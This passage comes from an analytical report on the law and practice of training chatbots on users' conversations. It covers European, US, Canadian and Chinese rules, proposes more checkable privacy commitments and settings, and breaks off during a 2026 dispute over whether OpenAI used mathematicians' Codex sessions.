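The company then has to show that it needs the data. Regulators should check whether a less intrusive method would work "just as effectively", and pay particular attention to how much personal data the company uses. Little evidence has been published about what users' chats add to a model, which weakens the company's legal case. A regulator could reasonably ask OpenAI whether a model trained only on volunteers' chats would be as good, and a company that had never made the comparison would struggle to answer. But providers still have some room, since a method that produces a slightly worse model is arguably not as effective.

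The last step weighs the company's interest against the interests of the people whose data it uses. Regulators consider how revealing the data is, how much of it there is, whether it concerns children, and how its use could affect people. They also consider what users could reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy doesn't prove that users expected it. It also matters whether the data was public, what relationship people have with the company, and whether the company will use the data only to adapt a person's own service or to change the product for everyone.

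Chats do badly on most of these counts because they are private and often revealing, and training on them changes a model that hundreds of millions of people use. In the providers' favour, users hand over their chats directly, so a company can easily tell them what it plans to do. The EDPB also cites a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could justify Meta's data collection, given its scale and because users could not reasonably expect it. That case concerned data Meta gathered from other websites and apps as well as its own, so it is more a warning to chatbot providers than a precedent.

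A company that would otherwise fail the last step can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing names with fake ones, leaving time between collecting data and training on it, and offering an unconditional opt-out from the start. ChatGPT's training switch is such an opt-out, because OpenAI doesn't ask users for a reason.

The right to object in Article 21 of the GDPR is weaker than OpenAI's switch in that people have to give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling reasons. But an objection covers data the company already holds, while the switch covers only new conversations. A European user who wants to keep last month's chat out of future training could therefore write to OpenAI to object, as well as turning off the switch. Neither step would do much about a model that has already been trained. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*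 calls the right to object "largely theoretical" by that stage.

Legitimate interest also doesn't cover everything people type. The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, political opinions and sexuality. To use it, a company needs explicit consent or another specific exception, and legitimate interest isn't one of those exceptions. Somebody who asks a chatbot about a lump is supplying health data, so a provider that trains on Europeans' chats without asking will almost certainly take in some protected information, even if it filters the chats.

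### The Cologne judgment on Meta

In spring 2025, Meta was about to start training its models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of European adults, around a year later than it had first planned, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025). Users had until 27 May to object. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer association, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction, and the court refused on 23 May.

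The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, which Taylor Wessing (2025) describes as an economic interest in developing and marketing a conversational assistant. According to heise online's *Urgent decision*, they also found that training needs very large amounts of data, that Meta could not reliably anonymise this data, and that no less intrusive method would work as well. Meta had told users about its plans in 2024 and given them a way to object. On balance, the judges held that the company's interests prevailed and that it did not need separate consent.

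The court also allowed Meta to train on sensitive information in those posts. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reported that Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, called the decision "unbelievable". According to a timeline by CR-online, Hamburg's commissioner, who supervises Meta in Germany, told the court that he had serious concerns and would start urgent proceedings of his own. He dropped that plan after the judgment.

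The Cologne ruling gives chatbot providers only limited support. It came from urgent proceedings and, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, does not bind other courts. It also concerns what Mondaq describes as "publicly posted content". The GDPR's exception for sensitive data that people have clearly made public themselves fits a Facebook post about an illness but can't cover a private question to a chatbot about one. The court's reasoning about the need for large amounts of data and the value of advance notice would apply more easily to chats. No European court appears to have ruled on whether a provider may train on private chats by default.

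### The Italian fine

The Italian case could have settled that question. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italians' data. It lifted the ban in April on several conditions, including an information campaign in the Italian media. In late 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month campaign on television, on radio, in newspapers and online, partly to teach people how to object to training on their data.

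The most important finding by the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data "without first identifying an adequate legal basis", as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) puts it. In the Garante's view, OpenAI broke the rules by not choosing a legal basis before training began, which leaves open whether legitimate interest would have been adequate if OpenAI had chosen it in time.

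On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision without considering any of this. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains the reasoning. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country where it has its main establishment. OpenAI had no European establishment when ChatGPT launched, so any national regulator could act. In February 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its main establishment. The judge held that the Garante should then have passed its unfinished case to the Irish regulator instead of issuing the fine nine months later.

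OpenAI has therefore been neither cleared nor found at fault, and the Irish regulator is presumably now responsible for the allegations. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the enforcement record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors", but this omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika.

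Ireland's Data Protection Commission may take a long time to act. PPC Land reports that in January 2025 an EU court found the commission had unlawfully refused to investigate a complaint about Meta that was filed in 2018, on the day the GDPR took effect. The commission's *Annual Report 2025* lists an inquiry into whether X lawfully used Europeans' data to train generative models. That inquiry covers public posts, according to Quinn's *Irish Watchdog Probes X Over AI ‘Data Grab’*, so chats have again gone unexamined.

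### Plans to change the European rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. According to a Council of the EU paper and the law firm Osborne Clarke, the proposal included an unconditional right to object, so people could have refused training without giving a reason. The voluntary opt-out switch in ChatGPT would have become a legal requirement.

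*Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides summarising the negotiations, reports that the EU's data protection bodies told lawmakers in February 2026 that the article was unnecessary. In April the member states opposed it too, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the same governments adopted a Council negotiating position that included a revised version, Article 88 bis.

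Under the terms described in *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), companies could process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest but would still have to weigh the interests involved. Health information and other sensitive data could appear in training material only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The Council also kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

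The Council's change to the right to object has had less attention, but it matters most for defaults. The Commission proposed an unconditional right, whereas the Council's text, according to Cornelißen, refers to the existing right in Article 21. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls Article 21 an opt-out "in specific cases" and notes that it would apply even if the new article didn't mention it. If this reading is right, European users would gain no new way to refuse.

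noyb goes further and argues that the text would let companies do almost anything with personal data as long as AI was involved, because it would presume that their interests prevail. That seems too strong if the weighing of interests survives, as Cornelißen says it does. But the wording could still shift the starting point, with regulators having to explain why a company's interest should lose. On the other side, the think tank CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) counts the Commission's version as a real gain because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back European developers. Both could be right, since a company that no longer has to worry about losing in court also has less reason to offer generous safeguards.

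None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), so noyb was mistaken in saying that Germany supported it. Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations can begin only after that. In early October, Parliament's political groups were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

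### What the AI Act asks about users' data

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained them on. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Under the European Commission's template for the summary, companies must state whether they trained the model on users' interactions with it, such as prompts, and whether they used data from their other products. If they used data from other products, they must describe those products in general terms and list the types of content involved, such as text or images.

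The template gives outsiders an official answer to a basic question about a model. If a provider told its customers something different, the contradiction would be public. A false answer could also bring a fine of up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But a provider would answer "yes" whether it trained on a thousand volunteers' chats or on nearly everybody's, and the template doesn't cover account types, opt-outs or de-identification. Distillation could also cause confusion, because a provider might report a strong model's answers to real users' questions as synthetic data. The summary is therefore more useful for catching a false claim that "we never train on user data" than for checking whether a provider respected one person's opt-out.

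### Why American providers don't have to ask

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Federal laws cover particular fields and leave wide gaps between them. The health privacy law, for example, binds hospitals and insurers, but normally doesn't apply when a patient pastes test results into a personal chatbot account.

Children are the main exception. Companies need a parent's consent before they collect personal data online from a child under 13. Revised rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, also require separate consent before a company passes a child's data to someone else for AI training. This is the closest federal law comes to requiring opt-in consent for training, and it doesn't cover adults or teenagers.

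About twenty states have general privacy laws. Many of these, including Virginia's, require consent before a company processes sensitive data such as a health diagnosis, but how that applies to a diagnosis mentioned in a chat is largely untested. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies covered by its privacy law to say in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models.

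The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people more rights than most privacy laws. They can ask a company what data it holds on them, have it corrected or deleted, stop the company selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising, and limit some uses of sensitive information. None of these rights lets them refuse training by the company that collected the data. The company must disclose its purposes, and its use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to them. A regulator could argue that training on a private conversation fails that standard, but a provider that announces training at sign-up has a decent counterargument.

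Two later Californian laws deal with AI directly. One, in force since 2025, makes clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it, which strengthens the argument that deletion requests should cover trained models. It is unclear how a company would comply, because removing one person's influence from a model is hard. The other has required developers of generative AI since January 2026 to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Any training data that covers a large share of the web will contain some, so users learn less from this disclosure than from the European template.

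### Broken promises and quiet changes

The United States has no general rule on defaults, so users there depend mostly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. A company that promises not to train on prompts and then does so has deceived its customers. In January 2024 FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models that this applies wherever they make the promise, including in privacy policies, advertisements and online marketplaces. They added that the agency could make a company delete models built on the data.

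The FTC treats a quiet change of policy in much the same way. The principle dates from a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course *Hooked on Phonics*. Gateway's website promised not to rent out customers' personal information, but the company did so anyway, then rewrote the policy to allow it and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. In a settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed to get customers' express consent before applying similar changes to data it had already collected. In February 2024 FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI, warning that it could be unfair or deceptive for a company to start training on people's data and tell them only through a retroactive edit to its terms.

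By this standard, Anthropic's August 2025 change looks fairly safe, because the company asked existing users to choose and excluded their old chats from training unless they resumed them. For resumed chats, Anthropic could argue that the user had agreed on the consent screen, and the FTC would then have to decide whether leaving a preset switch on counts as agreement.

These staff warnings are not law, and how strongly the FTC acts on them depends on who leads it. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general power over deceptive practices, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company violates that order.

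### Orders to delete a model

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them and turned it on for everyone. The next year its help page suggested that face recognition ran only if users turned it on, but this was true only for people in three American states and the EU. Everyone else had it on by default and couldn't turn it off until April 2019. The company extracted millions of face images from users' photos, combined them with public datasets, and used them all to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

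In its 2021 settlement with the FTC, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos, the facial data of users who had not expressly consented, and any models or algorithms it had built with users' photos or videos. It paid no fine. The case closely resembles chatbot training because it involved a default setting, a misleading help page and a commercial model built from private uploads.

The second order concerned Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers). The FTC alleged that the sign-up process let children under 13 register without a parent by claiming to be older, and that WW kept their data indefinitely unless a parent asked to have it deleted. In 2022 WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the illegally collected data, and destroy any models or algorithms derived from it.

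A regulator would probably hesitate to order the destruction of a leading chatbot's model because some chats should not have been in its training data. This would cost vastly more than destroying a small company's face recognition product, and it would affect every customer who relies on the chatbot. According to the EDPB, European regulators can order a company to erase part of a dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself, but the order has to be proportionate, and they can consider whether retraining would fix the problem. No regulator appears to have ordered the destruction of a large commercial language model. The threat is most credible for a smaller model trained mainly on the disputed data, such as a code completion tool or an abuse classifier.

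### Canada and China

Canadian privacy law is based on consent and has no broad equivalent of legitimate interest. Consent can be implied for less sensitive information, so an opt-out is sometimes enough, but companies generally need express consent when information is sensitive or people would not reasonably expect the use. On 6 May 2026 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators published a joint investigation of ChatGPT. They concluded that OpenAI's initial training of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke Canadian law. MLT Aikins' *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI's ChatGPT* lists failings in consent, transparency, accuracy, retention, access rights and accountability.

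The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia notes that most of the training data came from the public internet, so the findings are only partly about chats. But because Canadian law has a different starting point, the Canadian regulators asked whether people had agreed at all, whereas a European regulator would have weighed OpenAI's interests against those of the people affected.

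In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document requiring chatbot providers that train on users' input to offer a convenient way to refuse. If this is a menu option, users should be able to reach it from the main screen in no more than four clicks. The document does not set a default. Christakis did not find clear instructions in the DeepSeek documents he examined two years later, though he was not studying the Chinese version of the service. Users can check the four-click limit themselves, which makes it easier to verify than "reasonable expectations".

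### What regulators can see

A user can read the privacy policy, check the training setting and request a copy of their data. But the right to a copy ends once the provider has de-identified a chat, because the provider can then reply that it no longer knows whose chat it is, as OpenAI did about the leaked images.

European regulators have much broader powers to investigate. Under the GDPR, they can order a company to hand over any information they need, and they can inspect its premises and computer systems. A company that relies on legitimate interest should have documented the three-step test before it began processing the data, so a regulator can ask for the document and see whether the company seriously considered using less data. The regulator could also compare the list of people who had opted out with the records of what went into a training run. Under the AI Act, the European Commission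 can demand technical documentation and test the models itself.

The FTC has similar powers to demand documents, and it can also question a whole industry without accusing anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. One question was how the companies use or share personal information from people's conversations. Their replies mostly stay confidential, so users may learn little from them unless the FTC publishes a report or brings a case.

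The Canadian investigation shows how much regulators can reveal when they do publish their findings. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners established which sources OpenAI had used. The Office reported that fine-tuning had used a subset of users' conversations, and that OpenAI said it had first separated them from accounts. The regulators also ran some tests themselves, such as creating an account and exporting its data. They opened the investigation in 2023 and published their findings three years later, but did not assess any of the models that had replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by then.

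## What would a clear privacy commitment say?

Customers choosing a chatbot have little to compare except the providers' own promises, and regulators may find out only years later whether a provider kept them. A checkable commitment is a promise that a provider states precisely enough, and backs with enough evidence, that others can tell whether it was kept. Few current promises to chatbot users would qualify, and according to an old argument from economics, competition alone may not improve them.

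### Why careful providers gain little

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how trade can collapse when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose the values owners place on their used cars are spread evenly from nothing to $2,000, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so all the cars sell at one price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. A lower price drives away the owners of the best remaining cars, and the same problem occurs at every price until nobody trades.

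*Why We Can't Be Bothered to Read Privacy Policies* (Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar, 2003) applies the lemons-market model, in which buyers can't judge quality before they buy, to privacy. An AI provider that honours opt-outs has to build systems to keep those chats out of training, and it gives up the data. A careless provider can publish the same promise without doing either. Customers can't tell the two apart, so the careful provider wins few customers by being careful.

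The model also includes the cost of checking. Checking protects a customer only if the firm is dishonest but costs the same either way, so it is worthwhile only if enough firms cheat. At the balance point, the share of firms that cheat is *T* ÷ (*V* − *B*), where *T* is the cost of checking, *V* is the harm from a broken promise and *B* is the benefit of using the service. If a broken promise leaves a customer $100 worse off overall, one firm in five cheats when checking costs $20, and one in twenty cheats when it costs $5. If checking costs more than $100, nobody checks and firms have no reason to keep their promises.

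Vila and colleagues expected the real share to swing around this point, because customers stop checking when firms behave well, and firms then behave worse. They noted that firms can make checking easier with uniform standards or harder with obscure policies. Cecere, Le Guel and Omrani (2018) add in *Why Does No One Read Website Privacy Policies* that website operators know hardly anyone, including regulators, reads their policies, so they have no incentive to disclose what they actually do.

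The chatbot market hasn't collapsed as Akerlof's car market does, so the loss is more likely to appear in what people don't use chatbots for. Christakis argues that people who are unsure about confidentiality censor themselves or avoid the most valuable uses. A flour merchant who doesn't dare paste in a contract loses the benefit of having it checked, much as the owner of a good car can't get a fair price for it.

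Defenders of the market can reply that large providers have reputations to lose. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the things that counteract the problem. Brand names help because a disappointed buyer can stop buying. Chatbot providers also employ many people, any of whom might talk to a journalist, as the leak about Project Lily showed. A company caught breaking a promise can face action by the FTC or a data protection regulator, or a lawsuit from its customers.

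Business customers have already changed one provider's policy. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for its strongest models applied even to organisations that had previously had zero data retention. By 2 September 2026 the company was backing away from the rule after customers objected, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). But customers knew to object because Anthropic had announced the rule.

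A company's concern for its reputation protects users much less from failures that outsiders can't see. News of deliberate training on the chats of millions of people who had opted out would probably leak, because too many staff would know. But a fault that turns training back on for some of these users, or a filter that misses their old chats, might never become public. A scandal also does less damage if the company's loose wording allowed what it did. Project Lily embarrassed OpenAI, but having contractors read the chats of users who had not opted out was consistent with its published terms.

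### What the promise has to settle

To let customers check its privacy promise, a provider would have to specify which data the promise covers, which uses it rules out, which accounts it applies to, how long the provider keeps the data, every exception, how customers will hear of changes, what evidence the provider will offer, and what happens if the provider breaks the promise. Existing terms handle some of these well, but seldom all in one place.

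Which data and uses a commitment covers depends on a few words. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of late 2026, the company "may not train models on Customer Content", which means prompts and replies. The clause doesn't mention data derived from them, such as classifier scores or summaries. In its May 2025 services agreement, OpenAI promised not to use customers' content "to develop or improve the Services" unless they explicitly agreed. That promise is broader than Anthropic's in one way, because it also seems to rule out product analysis, but it may be narrower in another, because a research model that OpenAI never sells is arguably not part of "the Services".

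OpenAI has closed that gap for some customers. Its terms for US government customers also promise not to use their content "for commercial advantage", and not to train "any models" on it except for the customer's own benefit. The consumer terms that ConductAtlas recorded in March 2026 are much looser. They let OpenAI use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve" its services, so a single permission covers both answering a question and training the next model.

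A clear commitment would put exceptions next to the promise they qualify. Anthropic's commercial clause lists no exceptions, but a customer who turns on Development Partner Mode allows training under a separate document, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. The consumer terms that ConductAtlas recorded do put the exceptions for feedback and flagged chats directly after the opt-out. Anthropic also writes there that it "will" train on such material, which is franker than "may". Adding an exception can also make a promise more accurate. In its *Business terms* (2023), OpenAI promised without exception not to use customers' content to improve its services, although developers could already opt in to sharing their data. The 2025 wording is weaker on paper but describes the arrangement correctly.

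Anthropic can change its commercial terms 30 days after posting an update. The valuable part of this rule is that changes don't apply retroactively. But posting is a poor way to reach people, and the email Anthropic sent users about its 2025 policy change, which Wheeler recorded, was a better one.

The remedies are the weakest part of these contracts. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits. A flour business that paid $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, even if its pricing formula was worth far more. It could still ask for an order to make Anthropic stop. OpenAI's 2025 agreement has a similar limit but lifts it for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which would probably cover deliberate training on a customer's data.

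### Rewriting one sentence

OpenAI tells individual users that "we may use your content to train our models" and that they can opt out, after which "new conversations will not be used". OpenAI can't break the first statement, because "may" allows it to train or not. To judge whether it had broken the opt-out promise, outsiders would first have to agree on what counts as a new conversation, what counts as using it, and whether an edited copy is still the same conversation.

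A checkable version for personal accounts might read:

> While "Improve the model for everyone" is off, we will not use your conversations in ChatGPT or Codex to change the parameters of any model, including models we never release. "Conversations" means your prompts, files, recordings, coding environments and ratings, our replies, and anything we make from them, such as summaries, rewritten answers and copies without your name. This covers everything you send from the minute you turn the setting off, including new messages in old chats. We will also keep your earlier chats out of every training run that starts more than 30 days after that. There are two exceptions. We may train on a conversation if you rate a reply in it and tick "Also send this conversation for training". We may also train on Daybreak sessions, and we will remind you of this whenever you start one. When you delete a chat,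 we will erase every copy within 30 days, unless a law or court order requires us to keep it. We will email you at least 30 days before we change these rules, and the new rules will not apply to chats you have already had. Each year an outside auditor will compare our training data with the accounts that had this setting off, and we will publish the result. If we find that we trained on your chats by mistake, we will tell you within 30 days, keep them out of later models and pay you $100.

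The draft changes OpenAI's rules on feedback, Codex, earlier chats and de-identified copies but keeps the exception for Daybreak. The time limits and the $100 payment are only examples. Having a fixed payment matters more than the amount, because a user whose chat ended up in a training set could rarely prove a financial loss. Like Akerlof's guarantees, it puts the risk on the seller.

Suppose the owner of the flour business pasted in the contract on 1 March and opted out on 10 March, and OpenAI used the chat in a training run that began on 1 May. Under the present wording OpenAI could say that the chat wasn't new, but under the draft it would have broken its promise. Anyone with access to the training records could confirm this from the three dates, though the owner, who can't see those records, still couldn't tell.

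OpenAI would also have to change how it de-identifies chats. To keep the owner's earlier chats out of a training run, or to let an auditor check that it had, the company has to know which copies came from which account. It could store that link in a separate record that few staff can open, then destroy it after the audit. But the link could leak before then, so making the opt-out more dependable would slightly weaken de-identification.

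The draft is also much longer than the original, and most users won't read it, so they would need a one-line version beside the switch. The full text is mainly for journalists, lawyers and regulators, who can complain on users' behalf.

Providers have a sensible reason to prefer "may". A precise promise is easier to break by accident, and the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception, while a vague permission carries much less legal risk. A provider that adopted precise wording while its competitors kept "may" would take on a risk that they avoided.

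### What organisations can get

Business customers can get several protections that individuals can't. One is a data processing agreement, a contract that governs what a provider does with personal data on a customer's behalf. Under OpenAI's (2025) version, in force since January 2026, the company processes such data only on the customer's instructions, reports breaches, and returns or deletes the data when the contract ends. OpenAI also lists its subcontractors and gives customers 30 days to object to a new one. The agreement covers only personal data, so it would protect the directors' names in the flour contract but not the pricing formula. Protection for the formula depends on the no-training clause and, at Anthropic, on a term that treats everything the customer submits as confidential.

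Zero data retention goes further, because a provider can't later train on something it didn't keep. By default, OpenAI stores API prompts and replies in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. Customers can apply to have their content left out of those logs, but those approved must take on extra duties, such as policing their own users. As of late 2026, the arrangement covered 13 of the 28 API functions in OpenAI's documentation. Most of the others, such as file storage, saved conversations and batches of delayed requests, have to store something to work.

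OpenAI also keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. For some models, it may hold encrypted data from a conversation on its processors for up to 24 hours to answer follow-up requests faster. It can also withdraw a customer's zero data retention for a particular model after giving written notice. One fallback is to keep the content in encrypted logs that its staff do not read unless the law requires it. The other, meant for severe risks, lets staff read conversations that its classifiers flag.

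These exceptions matter more as models become more capable. Providers argue that some dangerous behaviour shows up only across many requests, such as when someone splits a cyberattack into harmless-looking questions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for its strongest models in November 2026, despite the headline on Willing's article. Eligible customers can temporarily have zero data retention for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, but Anthropic may withdraw this option. It is meant to last until Anthropic introduces a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data on their own cloud servers.

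OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar approach the company is trying, called Private Safety Processing. The content stays on the customer's own systems or, in a version still under development in August, on OpenAI's systems, encrypted with keys that the customer holds. Automated checks look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's staff don't see the text, even after an alert, unless the customer chooses to share it.

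OpenAI's data processing agreement also lets customers audit the company, but at most once a year, at their own expense, and only where data protection law requires it. Where the law permits, OpenAI can offer a summary of existing audit reports instead. All the results are confidential, so other customers can't use them to verify the same promise. If OpenAI let customers publish a short conclusion, checking would cost everyone less.

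### What individuals could have

Companies could easily extend a no-training clause to individuals who opt out, since only the wording would need to change. A public list of subcontractors would also be easy to provide. Christakis recommends something similar, a plain description of which vendors and teams can read full chats and which see only edited or derived data.

Zero data retention fits individuals less well because many people want their old chats, which a provider can't display unless it keeps them. A temporary chat is the closest equivalent, though the provider still keeps a copy for a while. Providers could encrypt the history with a key held on the user's phone, as OpenAI plans to do with keys that business customers hold, but someone who lost the key might lose every chat.

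Audits by individual users would be impractical for a service as large as ChatGPT. One auditor could report to all users, or the law could let a consumer association request an inspection. The business rule on liability would be worse than no rule, because it bases the limit on fees, so the limit for someone on a free plan would be zero.

### Settings that can be checked

A good promise also needs settings that match it, with separate controls like those OpenAI gives organisations that share API data. Individuals might get controls for training, human reading for quality, product analysis and personalised advertising. Christakis would separate training from analysis and from safety work. Safety checks can't be optional, so the settings page should describe them without offering a choice.

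To stop a rating from overriding these controls, the provider could record only the thumbs-down and ask for the conversation separately, using a box that is unticked by default. The provider would receive fewer rated conversations, but they would come from people who meant to send them.

A refusal should also remain in effect through app updates, device changes and lapsed subscriptions, and it should apply to new products from the start. The provider can ask again, but the setting should stay off until the user answers.

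Finally, users should be able to download a dated record of every change. For the owner of the flour business, it might look like this:

| Date and time | Control | Change | Made by | Rules in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February, 09:14 | Training | On | Default at sign-up | Version 11 |
| 10 March, 18:40 | Training | On to off | User, on phone | Version 11 |
| 4 June, 03:02 | Training | Off to on | System, after subscription lapsed | Version 12 |
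| 19 June, 08:25 | Training | Off | User, on laptop | Version 12 |

The fault in the third row would expose 15 days of chats, and the provider would know which ones to remove. OpenAI could have used such records to find out whose switches had come back on before the complaints of September 2026. A provider could still edit its own records, so it should also email the user whenever the setting changes. An email costs almost nothing and gives the user a copy that the provider can't alter. But the record would show only what the setting was. Somebody would still have to look at the training data to find out whether the training system applied it.

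### Sealed Mode

Christakis thinks better settings are not enough for the most sensitive conversations. He proposes Sealed Mode, a separate, clearly labelled area in chatbots, starting with health and wellbeing. In his short account of the study, he says today's protections depend on policies and switches that a provider can revise, while Sealed Mode would limit what the provider's staff and systems are able to do.

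The provider would not train on sealed conversations, apart from narrow safety exceptions that it defined in advance. It would not show advertisements in them or use their content to choose advertisements elsewhere, and it would delete them quickly. Staff could open a conversation only under written criteria, never at random to check quality, and each access would be recorded in a log that nobody could alter. The chatbot could still remember a user's medicines and allergies in a profile that stayed inside the sealed area and that the user could view and delete. This is the main practical difference from a temporary chat, which carries nothing over to later conversations and so is a poor fit for someone with a long illness.

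People could use the sealed area to hide abuse, so Christakis would have it refuse questions on other subjects and run automated checks for emergencies such as an imminent risk of suicide, with a person stepping in only when a serious warning appeared. When he published this proposal in March 2026, it was fair to doubt whether safety checks could work without routine human access. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has since made the idea more credible, but in August OpenAI was still testing it with early business customers, who have technical staff to manage storage or keys.

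Christakis accepts, mostly in a footnote, that his proposals could make a service slower, more expensive or less capable, and in some cases could reduce the quality of the model. He asks providers to keep these drawbacks small and to disclose them. He doesn't estimate any of them, so it is hard to say how many providers could afford a sealed area for free users.

People would also have to notice the sealed area and choose to enter it, and the evidence on defaults suggests that many wouldn't. Someone who asks for help with a letter to an employer and mentions a diagnosis halfway through would be in the ordinary chat. The chatbot could offer to move the conversation, but by the time it recognised the subject, the provider would already have the message. A sealed area for health wouldn't protect the flour contract, although Christakis says that the same reasoning extends to legal advice.

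ChatGPT Health already has a separate space and a no-training promise. The harder part of Christakis's proposal is limiting what the company's own staff can see and proving that those limits hold. He suggests encryption and secure hardware to limit access. To prove the limits hold, he considers public declarations by providers, technical standards and certification by regulators, without choosing between them. Declarations would be the quickest to introduce but the hardest to verify, and certification might not keep up with products that change every few weeks. He insists only that someone independent must be able to check, because otherwise Sealed Mode would be "a marketing label".

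## Can users find out whether their chats were used in training?

A user who wants to know whether a provider trained on a particular chat can ask the company or test its models from outside. In September 2026 two mathematicians questioned OpenAI about their unpublished work, and a biologist soon raised a similar concern about Anthropic. All three knew their subjects well enough to recognise their own ideas in a model's output, and journalists were following the story, so they had a better chance of getting an answer than almost any other user, but none received one that an outsider could check.

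### Buckmaster and the Codex drafts

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked together privately for about a year on the equations that describe how fluids move. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. On 15 August they proved that a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), as described by the Euler equations, can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force.

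On 8 September, just after the pair published, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Two days earlier, Buckmaster had asked OpenAI's researchers whether they had trained the model on the pair's Codex sessions or given it access to them. According to his account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), they said that the model had not looked up user data. When he asked again about training, he "did not get an answer".

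Buckmaster also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and that he was not accusing anyone. Some coverage was less careful. In the second headline of *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI "scraped" a Codex session, which he had not said.

#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI gave its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they set their newest model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of AI agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved an Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and had a proof by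 5 September.

The company wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, and that nobody had accessed "specific user data" to solve the problem. It said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. It said the proofs differ significantly, and that its Euler result involves no outside force while theirs does. It acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved the forced version first, and it had offered to show them its prompts.

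Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, denied to reporters that OpenAI had used the pair's prompts or proof, but accepted that the company's Navier–Stokes argument follows a similar method. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) includes the exchange among the posts and press reports it reproduces from both sides. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "now that we can see their work, the approaches appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

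#### How much the similarity proves

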